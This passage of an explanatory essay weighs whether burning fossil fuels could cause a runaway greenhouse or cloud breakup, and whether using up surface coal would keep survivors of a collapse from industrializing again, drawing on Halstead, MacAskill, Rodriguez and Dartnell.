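In most models, a moist or runaway greenhouse requires enormous amounts of carbon dioxide. James Kasting and Thomas Ackerman (1986) found that a moist greenhouse would take slightly over 10,000 ppm, and Colin Goldblatt and colleagues (2013) thought 30,000 ppm might trigger a runaway. Ramses Ramirez and colleagues' model (2014) came close to a runaway at 3,300 ppm, but only under what they called "the most alarmist assumptions possible". Max Popp and colleagues (2016) found a moist greenhouse at 1,500 ppm on an imaginary planet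 covered entirely by a shallow ocean. Halstead calculates that the equivalent for Earth is about 4,400 ppm, and Popp told him that the study is more relevant to planets around other stars. Halstead takes 3,000 ppm as the lowest conceivable threshold.

The table shows roughly how much fuel it would take to reach each threshold if two thirds of the new carbon stayed in the air, a higher share than today's 45%, and if all of it did. The estimates start from today's concentration of about 430 ppm and use about 2.13 GtC for each additional ppm of carbon dioxide.

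| Threshold | Concentration | Fuel needed if two thirds stays in the air | Fuel needed if all stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud breakup, lowest estimate | 1,200 ppm | 2,500 GtC | 1,600 GtC |
| Cloud breakup, middle estimate | 1,400 ppm | 3,100 GtC | 2,100 GtC |
| Cloud breakup, highest estimate | 2,200 ppm | 5,700 GtC | 3,800 GtC |
| Runaway greenhouse, lowest estimate | 3,000 ppm | 8,200 GtC | 5,500 GtC |

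There seems to be too little recoverable fossil fuel to cause a runaway greenhouse. Even if oceans and land absorbed no carbon, it would take 5,500 GtC, well above every estimate of recoverable fuel. The full resources estimated by BGR would be enough, so the difference between coal in the ground and coal that people can extract matters here.

The limited fuel supply gives much weaker protection against crossing the cloud thresholds. Most published estimates of recoverable fuel fall below 2,500 GtC, but Welsby's total and Halstead's worst case do not. Halstead says that 3,000 GtC would produce about 1,600 ppm, which is past two of the three cloud thresholds. That figure comes from a model of how the atmosphere responds to a sudden pulse of carbon, and it assumes the oceans have almost no time to absorb any. If a third of the carbon were absorbed over the centuries, the peak would be closer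 to 1,370 ppm. Burning the fuel quickly, as might happen in an economic explosion driven by AI, would raise the peak again.

### Carbon that fuel inventories leave out

Warming releases carbon from natural stores, so even a firm limit on fuel would not cap the total carbon released. Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, holds about 1,000 GtC, more than all fossil fuel reserves. The IPCC estimates that each degree of warming will release 18 GtC from permafrost this century, with a 90% range of 3 to 42 GtC. In models of a very high emissions path, permafrost loses a further 81 to 642 GtC between 2100 and 2300. The top of that range would add about 1°C of warming.

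Forests could add more warming, though probably not much. In some early models, the Amazon died back after 3°C of warming. In most newer ones, extra carbon dioxide helps the trees more than heat and drought harm them, although these models tend to leave out deforestation and fire. If carbon dioxide did not help the trees at all, which the IPCC considers very unlikely, tropical forests might lose 50 GtC per degree of warming, or 200 GtC at 4°C, which would add about 0.3°C. (Halstead says that losing 100 GtC would add 0.017°C, but his own method gives 0.17°C.) The IPCC expects losses in the southern part of the northern conifer forests to be roughly balanced by growth further north.

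The largest stock is methane clathrate, a kind of ice under the seabed and permafrost that contains 1,500 to 2,000 GtC, about as much as many estimates of recoverable fuel. A sudden release of 50 billion tonnes of methane could warm the planet by around 2°C within a decade. But most clathrate is deeply buried, and bacteria in the water would consume much of the methane before it reached the air. The IPCC puts the chance that clathrates will substantially warm the climate over the next few centuries at 1 to 10%. There is no sign of a massive release during the last warm period between ice ages, when the planet was about 1°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Halstead thinks clathrates may become more of a concern above 10°C.

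Excluding clathrates, high-end carbon losses from permafrost and the Amazon total about 840 GtC, which would add about 1.4°C of warming. If burning the fuel triggered the full loss, 1,700 GtC of fuel would be enough to reach the cloud threshold of 2,500 GtC in the table, but Halstead's 1,200 GtC would not.

These amounts don't support the stronger claim, proposed by Will Steffen and colleagues in 2018, that warming of about 2°C could set off a chain of feedbacks leading to a "Hothouse Earth". The feedbacks they listed would add only 0.47°C by 2100. About 3 million years ago, the planet was 3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times without tipping into a hothouse. Models also suggest that temperatures would stay roughly constant for a century after emissions stopped.

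### How much risk is left

Halstead estimates the chance that climate change directly causes human extinction by multiplying a few probabilities. He starts from his 1 in 500,000 chance that people burn all the recoverable fuel:

1 in 500,000 × 10% chance of a moist or runaway greenhouse = 1 in 5 million
1 in 500,000 × 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.6°C = 1 in 3 million

The 10% comes from a researcher he consulted, and he thinks it is too high. The second line assumes that 10°C would kill everyone, which he also doubts, because the main farming regions could still grow crops. For the clouds, he assumes a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing 1,200 ppm and a 50% chance that the breakup is real, so the risk would be 1 in 200,000 if the breakup caused extinction. His best guess for indirect routes, such as a war between great powers, is on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1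 in 1,000. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century.

The conditional probabilities in these calculations are cautious, but the 1 in 500,000 is not, because it covers only stalled decarbonization. Halstead sees only a slim chance that explosive growth driven by AI leads to catastrophic warming, but he doesn't include a number for it. A chance of 1 in 10,000 would make the first two results about fifty times larger. They would still be small, but his odds, though they look precise, depend mostly on what he left out.

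Luke Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes. They want more research on warming above 3°C and on how climate damage could combine with war, hunger and political breakdown to make societies collapse. Halstead's report partly supports their claim of neglect. He says that research on the effects of warming above 4.4°C is sparse, and that nobody has studied what a sudden cloud breakup would do to society. He guesses that it would cause mass starvation but that civilization would survive.

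The two positions are largely compatible. Halstead's estimates are low mainly because he thinks extreme warming is unlikely, while Kemp and colleagues are mostly concerned with how little anyone knows about what would follow it. They differ more on indirect harm, where Halstead admits that many of the factors in his model have essentially no literature. He also thinks a hotter climate would make it harder to recover from a collapse with some other cause, and his extinction estimates leave out this effect.

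## Whether survivors of a collapse could industrialize again

Burning coal could also harm the survivors of a collapse by leaving them too little of it. The philosopher William MacAskill develops this argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a defence of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. By collapse he means losing the ability to make most industrial technology. The argument has four steps:

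1. A nuclear war, pandemic or other catastrophe could destroy industrial society but leave survivors.
2. The first countries to industrialize relied on coal that miners could reach easily.
3. People are using up that coal.
4. Burning it therefore lowers the chance that survivors could industrialize again.

Longtermists care about whether survivors could industrialize again because a permanent failure to recover could mean losing almost as much of the future as extinction would. This risk would be a reason to stop burning coal even if coal had no effect on the climate.

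The geochemist Harrison Brown made much the same argument in *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954). He thought industrial society had grown up on rich ores and easily extracted fuels that were disappearing, so people probably couldn't rebuild it if it broke down. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the astronomer Fred Hoyle applied the idea to any intelligent species that might come after humans. He called reaching high technology "a one-shot affair" because the coal, oil and rich ores would be gone.

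Metals, which Brown and Hoyle also worried about, are a smaller problem than fuel. Much of the iron and copper people have mined is still above ground in buildings, vehicles and dumps, whereas coal can't be reused once it is burned. Some easily accessible coal remains, although *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, claims that people have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

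### How much surface coal is left

Survivors would mainly want surface coal, since they could reach it without digging deep shafts. In the book's online *End Notes*, MacAskill puts surface coal reserves in 2010 at 7,800 EJ, using the 2012 survey by Rogner and colleagues. That is slightly more than the energy in all the fossil fuel people burned from 1800 to 1980, which was about 7,400 EJ.

His total looks plausible. BP's 2020 figure for world coal reserves converts to about 22,000 EJ, so surface coal would make up a little over a third of reserves. The world now burns about 160 EJ of coal a year. If 40% of that comes from surface mines, which is a rough assumption, people have used about 1,000 EJ of surface coal since 2010, and the rest would last about a century at that rate of surface mining.

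MacAskill seems to have made a conversion error in his figures for North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, the world's largest coal mine. He says its coal contains 900 million tonnes of carbon and about 24 EJ of energy, but at 27 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, that much carbon corresponds to about 33 EJ. He compares the mine with the 44 EJ that he says the world used between 1800 and 1850. That figure must leave out firewood, because it comes to less than a gigajoule per person a year, well below the energy in people's food. With both corrections, the mine holds about three quarters as much energy as all the coal burned in that period.

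Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse for the Forethought Foundation, notes that the mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850. If carbon makes up half the coal's weight, the mine would be empty after about 20 years at its 2018 rate.

Rodriguez also argues that survivors could get at surface coal without advanced technology. That is true where a seam lies just under the soil, but modern surface mines use enormous machines to strip away tens of metres of rock. Wyoming's coal is also a long way from the sea, and early industrial Britain moved its coal mostly by water. We don't know what fraction of the 7,800 EJ people with picks and carts could use.

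Survivors might not need much coal, because they would need it only until they could build something better. A commenter on the post *Fruit picking as an existential risk* made a similar point about easily reached resources in general, saying that people would be fine once they had rebuilt the technology to reach the harder ones. However, survivors might have to rebuild more than once. MacAskill points out that a first collapse would be evidence that industrial societies are fragile. In his example, someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of collapse per century is 1%, and a 10% chance that the risk is 40%. After one collapse, that person should raise their estimate of the risk per century from about 5% to about 33%, although MacAskill says that more realistic assumptions would give a smaller increase. Rodriguez thinks there is enough fuel and other natural resources for one recovery,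 or perhaps a few, but is much less sure that there is enough for many.

If civilization collapsed in the next few decades, a shortage of surface coal would probably not prevent recovery. That risk grows if mining continues for another century.

The surface coal reserves contain only about 200 GtC, enough for roughly 0.3°C of warming. Extreme warming depends mostly on deep coal, which survivors could hardly use. Leaving the surface coal in the ground would therefore help protect the chance of recovery but do little to prevent the worst warming.

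### Did the first industrialization need coal?

The historian E. A. Wrigley makes the best-known case for the importance of coal in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). Before coal, he argues, almost all heat came from wood and almost all mechanical work from people and animals that ate plants. The land could grow only so much each year, so fuel, food and fodder competed for it. Coal removed that limit because it came from plants that had grown over millions of years. Wrigley calculates that to replace the heat from its coal, England would have needed 4.3 million acres of woodland in 1750, 11.2 million in 1800 and 48.1 million in 1850, which is about one and a half times the area of England.

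This shows that England could not have used so much heat without coal or imported fuel. Industry may have needed less, since a large share of the coal went to heating homes and people used coal wastefully because it was cheap.

In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2014), Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke tested coal's influence by comparing the populations of European cities at different distances from coalfields, before and after coal-powered technologies became available. Miners might have opened pits near cities that were already growing, which would make coal look more important than it was. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore also used each city's distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, when much of Europe's coal formed. Those rocks are about 300 million years old, so city growth could not have affected where they lie. They found that being near coal strongly affected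 city size from 1800 onward, and they attribute at least 60% of the growth in European city populations from 1750 to 1900 to coal.

The 60% could overstate what Europe would have lost without coal, because a comparison between cities cannot easily separate growth that coal created from growth that it moved from elsewhere. Some of the factories and workers that moved to the coalfields would otherwise have gone to cities with good rivers or ports.

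Gregory Clark and David Jacks reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007). They compiled historical data on the prices of firewood and of coal at the mine and at market, and on coal rents, the amount landowners earned from the coal itself after mining costs. They found that coal output grew mainly because demand rose, not because mining technology improved, and that the same expansion could have happened before 1760. Judging by the rents, owning coal reserves added a negligible amount to English incomes.

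But low rents are weak evidence about a world without coal. Rents stay low when coal is plentiful and many landowners compete to supply it. Water is cheap for similar reasons, even though nobody could do without it. If survivors can find coal near the surface, however, Clark and Jacks's findings imply that a lack of mining technology probably won't hold them back.

Historians also disagree about whether industrialization depended mainly on natural resources. Rodriguez describes one group who think that a growing market was enough, and that the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China could have industrialized with better luck. Others think Britain also needed cheap energy, high wages, and a culture that rewarded invention. The question is hard to settle because industrialization has started independently only once.

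MacAskill notes that some countries that industrialized later did not rely mainly on coal at first. Argentina and Brazil relied more on hydropower, oil and gas, and the Philippines relied on oil. But all three could buy machines from countries that had already industrialized. Survivors of a collapse would have no such suppliers, though they could copy the machines they found.

### Making heat without coal

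The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell examined the engineering in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015). His answer, as quoted by the Long Now Foundation, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." MacAskill wrote in 2022 that Dartnell's was the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of.

Mechanical power is the easier part. Dartnell imagines survivors attaching generators to windmills and waterwheels, and later building wind turbines and hydroelectric dams. Electric trains and trams could do much of the work of combustion engines. Rodriguez reports that researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while an average European's way of life takes about 40,000.

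High-temperature heat, which Dartnell points out is needed to make iron, steel, brick, cement and glass, would be harder to produce. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but it is difficult to reach blast-furnace temperatures with them, and they work well only in sunny places. He concludes that "there are few good options but to burn stuff". This is a little too strong, because steelmakers have melted metal with electric arcs since the early 1900s. But arc furnaces use a lot of electricity, so survivors would first need large dams or many turbines.

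Charcoal is the obvious fuel for making iron, since people used it for most of history. Ironmakers have to turn raw coal into coke, a nearly pure form of carbon, before they can use it, as the historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Collections* (2020). Charcoal is already mostly carbon and contains little of the sulphur that makes iron brittle. But it crumbles under weight, so a charcoal furnace can't be as tall as one that burns coke.

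*Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* describes Dartnell's main example, Brazil, where companies today turn fast-growing eucalyptus into charcoal and use it in blast furnaces to make pig iron. However, this industry depends on chainsaws, trucks and modern forestry.

The main constraint on charcoal is land. According to Penn State's *Running Out of Trees*, each charcoal furnace in nineteenth-century Pennsylvania used the trees from more than a square kilometre of forest a year. If the trees took 25 years to grow back, each furnace needed at least 25 square kilometres of woodland to keep running. Charcoal also required labour, and as many as 100 workers spent the autumn and winter making it for a single furnace.

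Modern plantations do much better. A rough calculation with typical Brazilian figures shows how far they could go:

20 tonnes of dry wood per hectare a year × 30% = 6 tonnes of charcoal
6 tonnes of charcoal ÷ 0.7 tonnes per tonne of iron = about 8.5 tonnes of iron

The world made about 40 million tonnes of pig iron in 1900. At this rate, making that much with charcoal would take 4.7 million hectares of plantation, slightly more than the area of Denmark. Woodland in a cool climate grows perhaps a quarter as fast, so the same output would take about four times as much land. Charcoal could therefore support a lot of ironmaking, especially for the small population that a collapse would leave, but it could not fuel all of today's steel production along with cement, glass and home heating.

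Survivors could also avoid much of the smelting by using scrap. Smelting uses carbon to strip the oxygen from iron ore, but scrap is already metal and only has to be melted. The designer Thomas Thwaites smelted his own ore when he tried to build a toaster from raw materials, and Long Now reports that the toaster worked for thirty seconds. By contrast, Rodriguez describes a machinist who built an entire metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, a project many others have since repeated. Scrap rusts, so it would help most in the first few generations.

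A shortage of cheap fuel could also keep survivors from developing better machines. Dartnell asks whether anyone without easily accessible coal would ever test the first, very wasteful steam engines. Early British engines pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel was cheap. James Watt's improved engine needed only a quarter as much coal, according to *Wood to Coal*, but Watt developed it by tinkering with a model of the earlier design.

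If survivors still had drawings or old engines to study, they could skip the wasteful stage. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that a restart would have to follow a different path from the first one, partly because the easy oil is gone. Their chances therefore depend heavily on whether knowledge survives. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. She also gives examples of lost skills. Europeans went without Roman concrete until 1824, although Roman buildings were still standing, and islanders in part of Vanuatu forgot how to make seaworthy canoes. Neither group had a manual, though even a manual can't teach everything a skilled furnace worker knows.

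### Rodriguez's estimate of the odds

Rodriguez estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering today's level of technology. The estimate comes from a rough draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 under Dartnell's supervision. She published it two years later with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong.

She assumes that survivors lose both farming and industry. People invented farming independently in several regions soon after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly. For industry, her best guess is an average wait of 10,000 years if history started again from the first farmers. Her pessimistic guess, which assumes that Britain was very lucky, is 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower things would go with the remains of the old civilization:

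| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All factors multiplied | 2.7–90 times |

This shortens the wait to between 100 and 3,700 years on her best guess, or between 1,000 and 33,000 on her pessimistic one. Most of the improvement comes from institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Excluding them, the range is 0.5 to 9 times, so recovery could take longer than the first industrialization.

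To get a probability, Rodriguez compares the wait with how long humans might survive natural dangers such as asteroids. Her results match a simple formula for a race between two random events. If extinction takes 870,000 years on average and recovery takes 30,000, near her slowest case, recovery comes first with this probability:

870,000 ÷ (870,000 + 30,000) = 97%

The 870,000-year figure comes from the survival record of the genus *Homo*. Rodriguez also tries a much more cautious figure, 14,000 years, based on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*. This reduces the chance to 32% in the slowest case.

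In this calculation, survivors always recover eventually unless they die out first. A lack of coal can delay recovery but can't prevent it permanently. MacAskill worries that it could prevent it permanently, so the 97% is not evidence against his argument. Anyone who thinks there is a 5% chance that industry is impossible without easy coal would have to subtract that from the 97% separately.

Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time. *Irrecoverable collapse*, drawing on an essay by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, adds that population may not recover after a disaster, and that technological progress depends on having enough people to make discoveries. If so, survivors could fail to industrialize even with plenty of coal in the ground.

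### Buying coal mines to keep them closed

At a conference on effective altruism, MacAskill suggested buying a coal mine to keep the coal in the ground. Halstead spent about 50 hours on the idea and spoke to more than ten experts, focusing on the United States and Australia. He concluded that most donors could do more good in other ways.

Coal mines cost much more than their list price. The economist Alex Tabarrok found one for sale at $7.8 million, but Halstead estimated that the buyer would also have to spend about $30 million restoring the land and compensate the landowner for lost commission on coal sales, bringing the total to more than $100 million. A 20-year lease on the North Antelope Rochelle mine would cost more than $6 billion in total.

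The law is often a bigger obstacle to buying coal and leaving it in the ground. Between 33% and 40% of US coal lies under federal land, where leaseholders must mine the coal or lose the lease. Australian states own their coal and decide who may mine it, and Halstead doubts they would choose an environmentalist. Germany's government gave no reason when it excluded Greenpeace from bidding for a mine.

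One commenter replied that buyers should look for unprofitable mines, which are far cheaper and which nobody would force them to operate. Halstead answered that the coal in those mines would probably stay in the ground anyway. His objection is strong if coal prices stay low, but weaker for a collapse a century away, because a mine that is unprofitable today could become profitable before then.

Another commenter estimated what the purchases would achieve, starting with the risk that civilization collapses and never recovers:

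2% chance of collapse × 5% chance of no recovery = 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million

The commenter guessed that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would remove 5% of this risk, or 50 in a million. By default, people would leave only 5% of the mineable coal, so doubling that amount means leaving another 5%. Each extra 1% of all fossil fuel left in the ground would then lower the risk by 10 in a million. If coal makes up half of the fuel that matters, leaving an extra 1% of the coal would lower the risk by 5 in a million.

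The commenter valued the world's coal reserves at $25 trillion, which makes 1% worth $250 billion. Other mines would replace about half of any coal that buyers withheld, so a net reduction of 1% would require buying 2%, for $500 billion. Spending a billion dollars this way would therefore reduce the risk by 0.01 in a million.

Nearly all of these inputs are guesses, including both probabilities in the first line. The $25 trillion is half of a rough market value, to allow for the cost of mining. At Halstead's price for North Antelope Rochelle, 1% of the world's reserves would cost about $50 billion, or $100 billion after doubling, which would make the purchases about five times more cost-effective. But assuming that only 5% of coal will be left makes the purchases look better, because every extra tonne is then very valuable. If demand falls and half the coal stays in the ground, saving another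 1% is worth only a tenth as much.

The same commenter thought that research on clean energy would do more per dollar. Suppose $50 billion a year doubled the rate of progress, so that the world stopped using fossil fuels a year sooner. About 1% of reserves would stay in the ground, reducing the risk by 10 in a million, or 0.2 in a million per billion dollars. That is 20 times the reduction per dollar from buying mines, and the commenter guessed that well-chosen research could be ten times better again. These figures are just as uncertain, but cheap clean energy would also keep coal in the ground in countries where no one can buy a mine.

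A reviewer of MacAskill's book objected that many readers would find it absurd, or at least too abstract, to decarbonize partly to save fuel for survivors, and that this reasoning gives too little weight to the billions of people who would die in the collapse. The argument probably wouldn't persuade many readers, since air pollution and climate damage are much more immediate reasons to stop burning coal. But it can still be correct, and it slightly changes the priorities, because it favours closing surface mines before deep ones even where the two produce the same emissions.
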